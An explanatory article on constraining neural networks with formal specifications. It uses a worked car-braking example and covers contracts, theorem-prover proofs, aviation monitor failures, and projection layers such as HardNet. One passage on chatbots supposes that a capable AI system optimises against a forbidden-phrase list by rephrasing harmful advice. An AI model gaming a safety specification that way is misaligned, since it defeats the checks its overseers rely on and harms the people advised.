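# Constraining AI Components with Formal Specifications to Bound the Effect of Model Uncertainty

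## Why a learned component needs a second, formal specification

Constraining a learned component with a formal specification is a safety engineering technique for cars, aircraft, industrial plants and other machines that contain machine learning. A learned component is a part whose input-output behaviour engineers have fitted to data, and it is now usually a neural network. Nobody has written down what it should do on every input or knows in advance which inputs it will get wrong. Engineers therefore leave the network's ordinary behaviour to the data and add a second specification, a mathematical condition that every output must meet, however well or badly the training went. If the condition rules out dangerous outputs, the network can still be wrong, but only within the limits set by the condition.

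For example, a network in a car approaching a stationary obstacle receives camera images and the car's speed, and outputs a braking command from none to full. Its designers trained it on recordings of good drivers, and it usually brakes smoothly. The added condition is that the car must brake hard enough to stop before reaching the obstacle. The network can brake a little harder than a good driver and still meet this condition, but if it fails to brake when the obstacle is close, it violates the condition and another mechanism has to intervene.

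### What training data and accuracy figures leave unspecified

A trained network is a function f from a set X of possible inputs to a set Y of outputs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) compares f with another function g, the true relation between inputs and correct outputs, which is usually unknown. The network is correct at an input x when f(x) = g(x). A network that has stopped learning is deterministic, so if it is wrong on an input, it will be wrong every time that input occurs, and the only randomness is in how often it occurs.

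The training set constrains f at only a finite number of points, and not always even there. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) notes that training is a heuristic search, and the finished network may give wrong answers even on its training examples. Between the examples, developers have only an assumption to rely on, which *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes as a kind of smoothness: an input that lies between training examples should get an output that lies between theirs. No team can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan, so a specification by data is always incomplete. The network may also have learned the wrong regularity, as happened with one system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

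An accuracy figure does not fill the gap, because it is an average over a test set. It gives the share of test inputs on which f was right, but does not identify the inputs outside the test set on which f is wrong. f tends to do worst on rare cases, because training usually minimises the average error, and a learning algorithm can lower that average by doing better in common situations and worse in uncommon ones. Accuracy can also change under distribution shift, when the inputs met in operation differ from those used in training or testing. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and moved to a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans. The accuracy measured at the university hospital may not hold at the new one.

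### What safety engineers expect instead

Safety engineers usually start by listing the hazards and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. They then write requirements to prevent each hazard or reduce its harm, and check the finished part against those requirements. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software, assumes that the requirements on each component are complete. Pai explains that aviation software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on rigorous development, with more rigour where a failure would do more harm. Both industries need a written definition of correct behaviour.

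*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) defines a formal specification as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do". Such a specification is useful for safety because a condition of a few lines can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set covers only the inputs it contains.

Much of current practice depends on having a specification. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed the 83 software methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half the verification methods and half the testing methods cannot be used, even if engineers can understand the implementation. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, testing is almost unaffected, but about three quarters of the verification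 methods cannot be used. A neural network for perception typically lacks both a specification and an interpretable implementation.

For many perception tasks, nobody can write the missing specification. Seshia and colleagues ask what one would look like for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. This difficulty is a large part of why engineers turned to machine learning for such tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this difficulty a persistent "specification bottleneck", with safety requirements scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations.

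### Randomness, ignorance and two meanings of "model"

Engineers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory (or "aleatoric") uncertainty is randomness in the world, and epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) explains the difference by noting that someone who knew the exact probability of every possible answer for a given input would have no epistemic uncertainty left, although the answer might still be random. In the braking example, uncertainty about whether a child hidden behind a parked van will step into the road is aleatory, given what the car's sensors can detect. Uncertainty about whether the network recognises a child in a carnival costume is epistemic, because the network's response to that image is already fixed, but nobody has tested it.

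As a rule of thumb, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. The distinction between the two is sharp only within a chosen model of the situation, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes. A coin toss, for example, counts as random until someone measures the coin's physical state closely enough to predict the result. Adding a sensor can also move the boundary. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the two-way split, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the rule of thumb.

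Estimates of a network's epistemic uncertainty, its uncertainty from lack of knowledge, are unreliable. *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (2025) cites experiments in which estimated epistemic uncertainty collapsed as networks grew larger, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A common method is to train several networks on the same task and treat their disagreement as a warning, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that training can destroy this signal even when the training objective is sound. A safeguard that acts only when the network's confidence is low will therefore miss confident mistakes, which is the best reason to apply a constraint to every output.

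Model uncertainty is also distinct from dynamics-model error, although both terms contain the word "model". The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that physicists and machine-learning researchers use that word differently. In machine learning, it usually means the trained function, or the class of functions from which training selects one. Model uncertainty therefore means not knowing on which inputs, or by how much, the learned component's output differs from the correct one. For a fixed network, this uncertainty is mostly epistemic, because f(x) either equals g(x) or does not. A control engineer's model is a set of equations, or sometimes transition probabilities, describing how the car moves. Dynamics-model error is the difference between the car's real motion and what that model predicts.

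Model uncertainty covers mistakes by the network, such as failing to command braking when it is needed. If the network brakes properly but the car slides further than the equations predict because the road is icy, the cause is dynamics-model error. A constraint on the braking command limits the harm from the network's mistake, but it does not automatically protect the car on ice, because engineers derived the constraint from those same equations.

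### Partial specifications in automotive software

In automotive software, the idea goes back to Salay and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, who reasoned that part of a specification is usually available even when a complete one is not. Their 2018 report defines a partial specification as a constraint, written in a formal language, that all input-output pairs of the function must satisfy. They define a complete specification as one that allows exactly one output for each legal input, whereas a partial one allows one or more. They developed the proposal in a separate paper, *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications* (2019).

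Salay and Czarnecki take their examples from pedestrian recognition. Being an upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, but not a necessary one, since some pedestrians use wheelchairs. Being less than eight feet tall is almost a necessary condition, but a person on stilts can be an exception. Other constraints concern changes to the input. Moving the pedestrian to another part of the image should not change the classification, and neither should adding a little snow, though with enough snow the object may be a snowman. Salay and Czarnecki concede that most such rules hold only "with high likelihood". They see a deeper problem in the fact that "leg" and "torso" are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

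Changing the requirement sometimes avoids this problem. Nobody can completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but Salay and Czarnecki think "detect obstacles within 10 metres" could be specified precisely and programmed conventionally with radar or laser ranging. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so the stricter requirement is enough for a car that only has to avoid people. It is not enough for a car that cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must choose between them. In the safety envelope they describe, a programmed component handles safety and the learned component is free to optimise within the limits. Seshia and colleagues similarly argue that engineers should specify the whole vehicle, for instance by the minimum distance it must keep from any object, and need not specify the network at all.

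The 2019 paper also grades the ways of using a partial specification. Adding it to the training objective only influences the network, testing against it provides evidence, and a proof on the finished network gives a guarantee. These distinctions have held up well, but two of the grades look too generous. The paper lists falsification, a search for inputs that violate the specification, as a guarantee, although failing to find violations does not prove that none exist. It gives the same grade to switching to a conservative classifier when the network's confidence is low, although a network that is wrong but confident would never trigger the switch.

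### Nominal behaviour, constraint and their intersection

The general scheme needs only two sets for each input x. The nominal behaviour N(x) is the set of outputs the learned component produces, or is meant to produce, when nothing restricts it. The constraint C(x) is the set of outputs allowed at x. The aim is to admit only outputs in the intersection N(x) ∩ C(x).

When designers describe the nominal behaviour as a range, such as any braking that passengers would find comfortable, the intersection will often contain several commands, any of which will do. A network in operation delivers only one output, so N(x) has the single member f(x). The intersection is therefore f(x) if f(x) lies in C(x), and empty otherwise. Far from the obstacle, nearly every command is allowed, including no braking, and the network's output is used. Close to the obstacle, only hard braking is allowed. If the network's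 output there is to coast, the car still needs a command, but none satisfies both specifications.

The intersection alone is therefore not a working design, because the system still needs an output when f(x) falls outside C(x). One remedy is to replace f(x) with an output in C(x), commonly the nearest one, which here is the gentlest braking that still stops the car in time. The other is to fall back on a simple action fixed in advance, such as full braking. Both remedies keep the constraint but give up the nominal behaviour at that input. The constrained component is the network together with whatever keeps its output inside C(x). Some designs build the constraint into the network itself, so that f(x) can never fall outside C(x).

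The guarantee holds only if C(x) has at least one member, a condition Salay and Czarnecki include in their definition. If the car is already too close to stop, C(x) is empty, and neither correction nor fallback can restore the guarantee. The constraint therefore has to take effect while the car can still stop.

### The bound, and what it leaves open

Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss, a number for the harm that follows if the system produces output y at input x. Let z be the output that the constrained component finally delivers. Since z belongs to C(x),

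ℓ(x, z) ≤ max { ℓ(x, y) : y ∈ C(x) }.

The inequality holds because no member of a set can have a larger loss than the worst member. (If the set has no worst member, the least upper bound replaces the maximum.) The inequality is useful because its right-hand side does not depend on the network's weights, training set or error rate. Whatever the network does, the loss at x is at most the largest loss over the allowed outputs. Without the constraint, the only comparable bound is the largest loss over all of Y, which for the car includes not braking at all. Where the outcome also depends on chance, ℓ(x, y) can stand for the expected loss, but the actual loss on a particular occasion can then exceed the bound.

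The bound also holds under distribution shift, provided that inputs stay within the operational domain, the range of conditions in which people may use the system. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023) states that every safety-critical system needs a precise definition of this domain. If the worst allowed loss is at most B for every input in the domain, then the average loss is at most B for any mix of those inputs. The average may rise if hard cases become more common, but it cannot exceed B.

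How low B can go depends on how much C(x) excludes. If C(x) is all of Y, the constraint has no effect. If C(x) always has a single member, the specification is complete and the network is unnecessary, so Salay and Czarnecki would have the engineers write an ordinary program instead. Useful constraints lie between these extremes. Making C(x) smaller overrides the network's output more often, sometimes when that output was correct. For example, the car might brake hard for a plastic bag that the network had correctly classified as harmless.

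The bound does not ensure good performance inside C(x). A car that stops a hundred metres before every obstacle satisfies the braking condition but has no practical use. Good performance still depends on training and testing, because the constraint only limits the harm bad behaviour can do.

Errors in C are more serious. The constraint may overestimate how well the brakes work, or it may omit a hazard. For example, a rule that covers only the obstacle in front permits an emergency stop with a lorry close behind. In either case, every output passes the check and the inequality still holds for the set as written, but the set contains outputs whose real loss is larger than the engineers calculated. Verifying a component against its specification also does not show what happens when components interact, even when each meets its assumptions, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out.

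The car must also compute C(x) from the x that its sensors and perception software report, which may differ from the true x. If they miss the obstacle, the constraint is computed for an empty road, where coasting is allowed, and the mechanism that should have intervened passes the command without an alarm. The car can also leave its operational domain unnoticed, because the detector may, as the National Academies warn, be a learned component with errors of its own. The bound contains no probabilities, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

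## Deriving the constraint from the system's safety requirement

The bound is only as good as the set C(x), so engineers try to calculate C(x) from a requirement on the whole system. They state what must never happen, describe mathematically how the system and its surroundings can behave, and look for a set of safe states that they can always keep the system in. C(x) then contains the outputs that keep the system in those states. For the car approaching a stationary obstacle, the calculation takes only school algebra.

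### The braking example in numbers

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the obstacle is 36 m ahead. Every half second the network outputs an acceleration a between −6 m/s² (full braking) and 2 m/s², and the car holds it until the next decision. The requirement is that the car does not hit the obstacle. In the model, the obstacle stays where it is and the car accelerates exactly as commanded, so full braking is guaranteed to deliver 6 m/s².

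Two numbers describe the state: the gap d and the speed v. A positive gap is not enough, because a car one metre from the obstacle at 20 m/s still has a positive gap. It also needs room to stop, and braking at 6 m/s² from speed v takes v²/12 metres. The states with enough room are

S = { (d, v) : v ≥ 0 and v²/12 ≤ d }.

S is an invariant set, meaning that from every state in it, some available action keeps the system in it. Full braking is such an action here because it shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount. At 20 m/s the car needs 33.3 m to stop and has 2.7 m to spare. After half a second of full braking, its speed is 17 m/s, the gap is 26.75 m and the stopping distance is 24.1 m, which leaves the same margin. No larger set would be safe, because from any state outside S even full braking ends in a collision.

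To find the allowed commands, the engineers calculate where each one takes the car. After half a second at acceleration a, the speed is 20 + 0.5a. The car has covered 10 + 0.125a metres, which leaves a gap of 26 − 0.125a. The new state lies in S if

(20 + 0.5a)²/12 ≤ 26 − 0.125a,

which simplifies to a² + 86a + 352 ≤ 0. This holds for a between about −81.7 and −4.31. The brakes cannot exceed 6 m/s², so C(x) runs from −6 to about −4.31.

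If the network proposes −2, the mechanism must reject it. By the next decision, the car would be doing 19 m/s with 26.25 m left, and it would need 30.1 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it would hit the obstacle at nearly 7 m/s. Checking only the present state would miss this, since the car is still inside S when the network makes its proposal, so the mechanism must also check the state the car would reach by the next decision.

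The same calculation for other gaps shows that the constraint tightens as the gap shrinks. At 20 m/s, the constraint excludes no actions if the gap is 47 m or more. At 43.3 m the car may coast but not accelerate, and at 40 m it must brake at 1.9 m/s² or harder. At 33.3 m it must brake fully, and at any smaller gap C(x) is empty.

If the car starts in S and every command comes from C(x), each step ends in S, so the car never hits the obstacle. It cannot hit the obstacle in the middle of a step either, because it only moves forwards and still has a gap at the end. This argument depends heavily on the braking figure. Stopping from 20 m/s in 36 m takes at least 5.56 m/s², so if worn brakes deliver only 5.5, the car is already too close to stop in time, even though the calculated margin is 2.7 m. After one step of full braking, the car would be travelling at 17.25 m/s instead of the predicted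 17, which would reveal the error too late to prevent a collision. Engineers therefore have to choose a pessimistic braking figure in advance and accept that the car will brake earlier than it usually needs to.

Few systems have an invariant set that can be written in one line. Rueß and Burton call the set of states known to be safe a safety envelope, and recommend erring on the small side. Leaving out some safe states reduces performance but not safety, provided that the smaller set is itself invariant. Rueß and Burton concede that engineers know very little about how to construct such envelopes systematically.

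### Weakest preconditions and contracts

The backward step computes what computer scientists call a weakest precondition. For a program P and a set S of acceptable results, the weakest precondition wp(P)(S) is the set of all starting points from which P is certain to end in S. It is called "weakest" because it excludes only starting points that don't guarantee an acceptable result. In the braking example, P is half a second of motion, and a starting point consists of a gap, a speed and a command. For a given gap and speed, C(x) is the set of commands that put the starting point in wp(P)(S).

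The method also works when the learned component sits further from the brakes. Rueß and Burton consider a perception network that reports to a conventional controller, and they require

perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S) for every x in S.

Suppose the network estimates the gap and the controller applies the gentlest braking that C(x) permits for that estimate, or full braking if C(x) is empty. If the true gap is 36 m and the network estimates 40 m, the controller brakes at only 1.9 m/s² and the car leaves S. An underestimate only makes the car brake harder. The network must therefore never overestimate the gap, which is a much weaker requirement than estimating it accurately.

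If engineers later replace the controller, their proof about the network still suffices as long as the new controller guarantees S for every report for which the old one did. This means wp(old controller)(S) must be a subset of wp(new controller)(S). Rueß and Burton print this inclusion in reverse, which would allow a new controller that needs better reports than the network has been shown to give.

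Teams that build the parts separately can write such conditions as contracts. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen et al., 2024) defines a contract as a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component implements the contract if it delivers G in any environment that satisfies A. The brakes' contract might assume a command between −6 and 2 m/s² and guarantee that the car accelerates accordingly for half a second. The network's contract assumes that the car is in S and guarantees a command in C(x). The contracts are compatible because the brakes accept every command in C(x), and the resulting motion returns the car to S in time for the network's next decision.

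Engineers can also calculate a missing component's contract from the others. This quotient contract is the least demanding one that, combined with the remaining components' contracts, ensures the contract of the whole system. The name is an analogy with division, since dividing the car's contract by the brakes' contract gives the network's. Sometimes no component can meet the quotient contract. If the brakes deliver only 5.5 m/s², for example, no network can stop a car travelling at 20 m/s before it hits an obstacle 36 m away, so retraining the network would not help.

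Deglurkar and colleagues worked out a quotient for a driving system tested on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore. They started with the required behaviour of the whole system and the measured behaviour of its route planner and controller, and derived a condition on the network that predicts where other road users will go. The condition links that network's errors to the uncertainty it reports, because the planner keeps further away from a vehicle when the reported uncertainty is high. Their contract is probabilistic and they estimated its terms from data, so its accuracy depends on how representative the data are.

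### Constraints that engineers can write without a formula for the output

The braking range depends on equations of motion. Engineers who have no such equations can often still specify how outputs should compare with one another.

| Kind of constraint | Example for the car | Inputs needed for a check |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | At 20 m/s and 36 m, the command lies between −6 and −4.31 m/s² | One |
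| Ordering of several outputs | Within 40 m, "brake" scores higher than "coast" | One |
| Monotonicity | At the same speed, a shorter gap never leads to gentler braking | Two |
| Invariance | Repainting the obstacle does not change the command | Two |

Monotonicity and invariance relate the outputs at different inputs, so they do not define a set C(x) for each input separately. They are also weak on their own, since a network that always coasts satisfies both because its output never changes. They are useful because they let engineers extend a result checked at one input to other inputs. If a monotone network brakes at 5 m/s² when the gap is 36 m, it brakes at least that hard at 35 m, where the constraint requires 4.93 m/s². Checking the network at 36 m therefore covers every gap from 35 m to 36 m at that speed.

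Salay and Czarnecki add a generalisation of invariance called equivariance, in which a particular change to the input must produce a particular change in the output. For example, if a function lowers the resolution of an image, rotating the input should rotate the output by the same angle. Rueß and Burton propose resilience, which requires the output to stay equal or similar under any sufficiently small change to the input. Allowing similar outputs matters because a network that had to give exactly equal outputs for all neighbouring inputs would have to give the same output everywhere, since a chain of small changes can turn any image into any other.

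Some of the constraints on Salay and Czarnecki's list depend on context. One, for example, forbids classifying a figure in a shop window as a pedestrian, because it may be a mannequin. Such a rule cancels detections, so the car drives less cautiously when the rule is wrong. By contrast, enforcing the rule that a network must never overestimate the gap too strictly only makes the car brake early. Salay and Czarnecki also mention statistical constraints, such as the known distribution of pedestrians' heights. Engineers cannot use these to reject a single output, but they can use them to detect when a large batch of outputs, or the training data, departs from what they expected.

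### Carrying the constraint into a proof about the whole system

A derived constraint splits the safety proof into two parts. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the split as

ψ(N) and, for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

Here N is the network, ψ is the constraint on it, S is the conventional software around the network (not the invariant set), W is a model of the physical world, and Φ is the safety property of the whole system. The first part concerns only the network, and a specialised solver can prove it. The second part assumes nothing about the network except ψ, so a mathematician can reason about it without looking at the network's weights.

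Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 units, and the car must never leave the road. Let x₀ be the current sensor reading, x₁ the previous one, and N(x) the change in sideways velocity that the network commands. The proof requires

|N(x) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

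This is an output range that depends on the input, like C(x) in the braking example. If the car was at 0 and is now at 1, the network must command a change between −3.25 and −0.75, which steers the car back.

The engineer writes ψ once in the Vehicle language. The Vehicle software translates it into a training objective, queries for a solver, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover, which checks every step of a proof that a person constructs. Daggitt and colleagues connected Vehicle to four provers (Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra) and proved the crosswind theorem in each. The proof is by induction over time steps, so it covers a journey of any length, whereas automatic tools that calculate all reachable states rarely get beyond a few hundred steps. Teuber and colleagues had earlier split a safety proof in the same way, but they joined the two parts on paper, so no computer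 checked that both parts used the same ψ.

A second case is a device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The constraint is that the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose must not exceed a safe limit. This is enough to keep the concentration safe permanently if the device waits at least until each dose has peaked before giving the next, because the concentration is then falling whenever a new dose arrives. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines. Daggitt and colleagues also trained a small network that satisfies the constraint, which shows that it is achievable.

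The theorem covers a simplified patient, modelled as a single volume of blood. It applies only to body temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C and weights from 50 to 100 kg, among other limits, so it gives no guarantee for a patient with a fever of 40.5 °C. The device would need a separate input check to detect such a patient. The theorem provers also assume ψ(N) without checking the solver's result, so a bug in Vehicle or in the solver could make the conclusion false even though the provers accept the proof.

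### Choosing a property that matters to the system

None of these methods helps if the engineers start from the wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, study systems in which a simple monitor checks a complex component. They recommend taking the monitored properties from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, rather than from the component's software requirements. Critical software usually meets those requirements, and when an aircraft system fails, the fault is often in the requirements.

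Their example is a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. By their account, two engines flamed out over Europe because their feeder tanks were empty, and the feeder tanks for the other two were very low, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew diverted to Amsterdam. Two computers, both with known faults, controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks, and the one rated healthier was in charge. It calculated the correct pump commands, but its fault prevented it from sending them to the pumps.

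A separate device monitored the fuel level and generated a low-fuel warning. The aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore this warning unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Each part met its requirements. The mistake was in the rule for rating a computer's health, which affected the requirements of both the fuel computers and the warning computer. Checking these computers against their requirements would not have revealed it.

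Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. That is a property of the aircraft rather than of any particular program, and it would have been violated early in the flight, whatever had stopped the pumps. The suggestion has the benefit of hindsight and depends on working fuel sensors, but the reasoning also applies to learned components. A detection network can meet a target for accuracy or response time while the car drives into a wall. Whether the car crashes depends on how the gap compares with the stopping distance, so the constraint should come from that relation.

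A system-level property can still be the wrong one. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly. It had a monitor that checked for faults in a data bus, the shared line that carries sensor readings. The designers had reasoned that an airliner does not roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so any higher reading must be faulty. The stalled aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they were trying to recover.

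The monitor worked as specified, and a formal proof of its correctness would have succeeded. But the designers cared about a broken data bus, and the monitor treated an implausible roll rate as the sign of one. That inference was sound in normal flight but failed in an emergency, when the pilots most needed their instruments. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that a better monitor was possible for this subsystem and suggest redesigning the bus, for instance by adding check digits that expose corrupted data directly.

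The consequences of a false alarm also differ between the two aircraft. A mistaken fuel warning sends the pilots to a checklist, whereas a mistaken bus reset can leave them without instruments during a stall. Engineers deriving a constraint therefore have to examine the fallback as well. Full braking, for example, is a poor fallback when a lorry is close behind.

### Systems with open-ended outputs

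A braking command is a single number with a known physical effect. A chatbot's answer can be any text, and its effect depends on who reads it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to AI systems in general. Their framework combines a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a probability bound. They rank possible specifications by how much safety each would give if it worked:

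| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by an opaque AI system |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties |
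| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |

The braking constraint is at level 3, which Dalrymple and colleagues regard as routine in the design of automatic controllers. Level 4 covers far more but reintroduces model uncertainty into the constraint. If a rule forbids hitting a person and a network is used to identify people, the rule permits hitting anyone the network fails to recognise.

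Dalrymple and colleagues describe several obstacles at the higher levels. To ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the specification would need a detailed model of the world, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. People also disagree about what harm is. A measurable substitute, such as a list of forbidden phrases, may track harm well until a system starts optimising against it, and a capable system could then give the same advice in other words. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

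Dalrymple and colleagues reply that AI could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. They also point out that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. The first reply is promising for levels 3 to 5, where humans can check the proposals. The second is a fair defense of the framework, but it does not make the specification any easier to write.

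A more modest approach is to constrain the interface between an open-ended system and the rest of a machine. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda without experimental results, applies this idea to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many newer robots. The foundation model itself remains unverified, but it has to express what it perceives as structured data, such as a list of objects with positions. A contract for that data fixes the vocabulary, units and coordinate system, how long each entry stays valid, and how the model must report uncertainty. When an assumption of the contract fails, for instance because a camera is too dirty, the correct output is "unknown".

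Conventional software can then calculate C(x) from the structured data and check every proposed action, regardless of the reasoning that produced it. The weak point is the translation from images to data, because a correctly formatted entry can still contain the wrong distance. The agenda lists verifying such translations among its targets, but nobody has a general method for doing so.

The reach of a constraint therefore depends less on the model's complexity than on how the model acts on the world. A language model may plan a car journey by any method if its only influence on the car is an acceleration between −6 and 2 m/s². Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from biology, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, whether a person or a machine places the order. When a chatbot advises a person, its text is the action, so engineers have no narrower channel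 to constrain.

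## Building the constraint into the network's output

Once engineers have derived C(x), they can prevent the network from outputting values outside C(x) by adding a final enforcement layer that maps its raw output to a member of C(x). For the car travelling at 20 m/s, 36 m from the obstacle, C(x) runs from −6 to about −4.31 m/s². If the raw output is −2 m/s², the layer returns −4.31 m/s².

The usual alternative is to add a penalty for each violation to the training objective, but the penalty acts only on the training inputs. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) trained networks on 50 points of a curve that had to avoid certain regions. The training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, and the test ran from −2 to 2. The largest violation averaged 3.70 with the penalty and 3.16 without it, so the penalty did not help outside the training range. A network with an enforcement layer had no violations.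 Its mean squared error was also lower, at 0.16 compared with 1.85 for the plain network, because the constraint provided information about the curve where there were no data.

Two designs from 2020 already gave such guarantees. One, safe predictors, blends several predictors, each built to satisfy some of the constraints. In the other, ConstraintNet, the network outputs weights, and the final layer uses them to average the corners of the allowed region. The corners in the braking example are −6 and −4.31, and every weighted average lies between them. But a box-shaped region for 20 outputs has more than a million corners, so newer layers work directly with the inequalities that define the region.

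### Projection onto one inequality

Suppose the output y is a list of numbers and the constraint is a·y ≤ b, where a·y stands for a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + … . If y satisfies the inequality, the layer returns y unchanged. Otherwise, it returns the nearest point that satisfies the inequality, which is called the projection of y.

The excess to remove is a·y − b. Moving from y to y − ta lowers a·y by t|a|², where |a| is the length of a, so the excess disappears at t = (a·y − b)/|a|². The layer therefore computes

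P(y) = y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / |a|².

No allowed point is nearer to y than the one the formula gives. A step of length s changes a·y by at most |a|s, so removing the excess a·y − b takes a step of length at least (a·y − b)/|a|, which is the length of the step in the formula.

In an example from Min and Azizan, the first of two outputs must be at least as large as the second, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The raw output (3, 5) has an excess of 2, and |a|² is also 2, so the layer subtracts a once and returns (4, 4). The formula has a derivative almost everywhere, so developers can train the network with the layer in place.

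### How much error can remain

Let y be the raw output, p its projection onto C(x), and w the correct output. Suppose that C(x) contains w and is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and the straight line between any two of its members. Then projection never increases the error:

|p − w| ≤ |y − w|.

To prove this, take any t between 0 and 1. The point p + t(w − p) lies on the line from p to w, so it belongs to C(x) and cannot be nearer to y than p is. Written out, this condition is

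−2t (y − p)·(w − p) + t²|w − p|² ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives (y − p)·(w − p) ≤ 0. Therefore

|y − w|² = |y − p|² + |p − w|² − 2(y − p)·(w − p) ≥ |y − p|² + |p − w|².

The squared error falls by at least the square of the distance the layer moved the output.

If the loss is the distance from the correct output, the general bound implies that the loss is at most the diameter of C(x), the largest distance between two of its members. This holds however wrong the raw output is, because both p and w belong to C(x). It requires neither convexity nor a nearest point, so it applies to any layer that always returns a member of C(x).

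The car's commands range from −6 to 2 m/s², so an unconstrained network can be wrong by as much as 8 m/s². At 36 m, the allowed interval is about 1.69 m/s² wide, which limits the error to the same amount. If a good driver would choose −5 and the network proposes −2, the layer changes the command to about −4.31, reducing the error from 3 to 0.69. At 47 m, every command is allowed, so the error can again be as large as 8 m/s².

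Both results fail if the correct output lies outside C(x). For the harmless plastic bag, the correct command is to coast, but the layer turns an output of 0 into −4.31. In general, the error is at most the diameter plus the distance from w to C(x), here 1.69 + 4.31 = 6. Engineers can look for this problem before deployment by measuring what share of the good drivers' recorded commands violate the constraint. A large share means the constraint is stricter than necessary or the recordings are worse than the engineers thought.

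### Many constraints at once

There is generally no formula for the nearest point that satisfies several inequalities, because correcting one violation can create another. Current layers handle this in different ways, and for some the non-expansion result (that projection never increases the error) no longer holds.

HardNet uses a formula to correct the network's output y for an input x so that it satisfies bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵘ(x), where each row of the matrix A(x) defines one constraint with a lower and an upper limit. The layer calculates the correction e that each row needs, which is zero for rows already within their limits, and adds A⁺e to the output, where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, this changes Ay by exactly e, so the value of each violated row moves to the limit it violated and the other rows keep their values. The inverse exists only if no row of A is a linear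 combination of the others, so there can't be more constraints than outputs.

HardNet does not always return the nearest allowed point, and its result can be farther from the correct output than the raw output was. For example, suppose the constraints are y₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ + 3y₂ ≤ 3, the raw output is (0, 1) and the correct output is (0, 0). HardNet lowers y₂ to 0 and keeps y₁ + 3y₂ at 3, so it returns (3, 0). This increases the error from 1 to 3, whereas the nearest allowed point is (0, 0), the correct output.

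*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the limit on the number of constraints. For every sufficiently small group of constraints, its layer calculates a candidate output at which every constraint in the group holds with equality. It discards the candidates that violate any other constraint and returns the remaining one nearest to the raw output. If C(x) is a bounded region, each corner is the candidate of some group, so at least one candidate always remains. A second network can shift candidates along the boundary, which helps with the task, but non-expansion then no longer holds in general. The number of groups can reach 2ᵐ − 1 for m constraints, or more than a million for 20. The output can also jump when two candidates are equally near.

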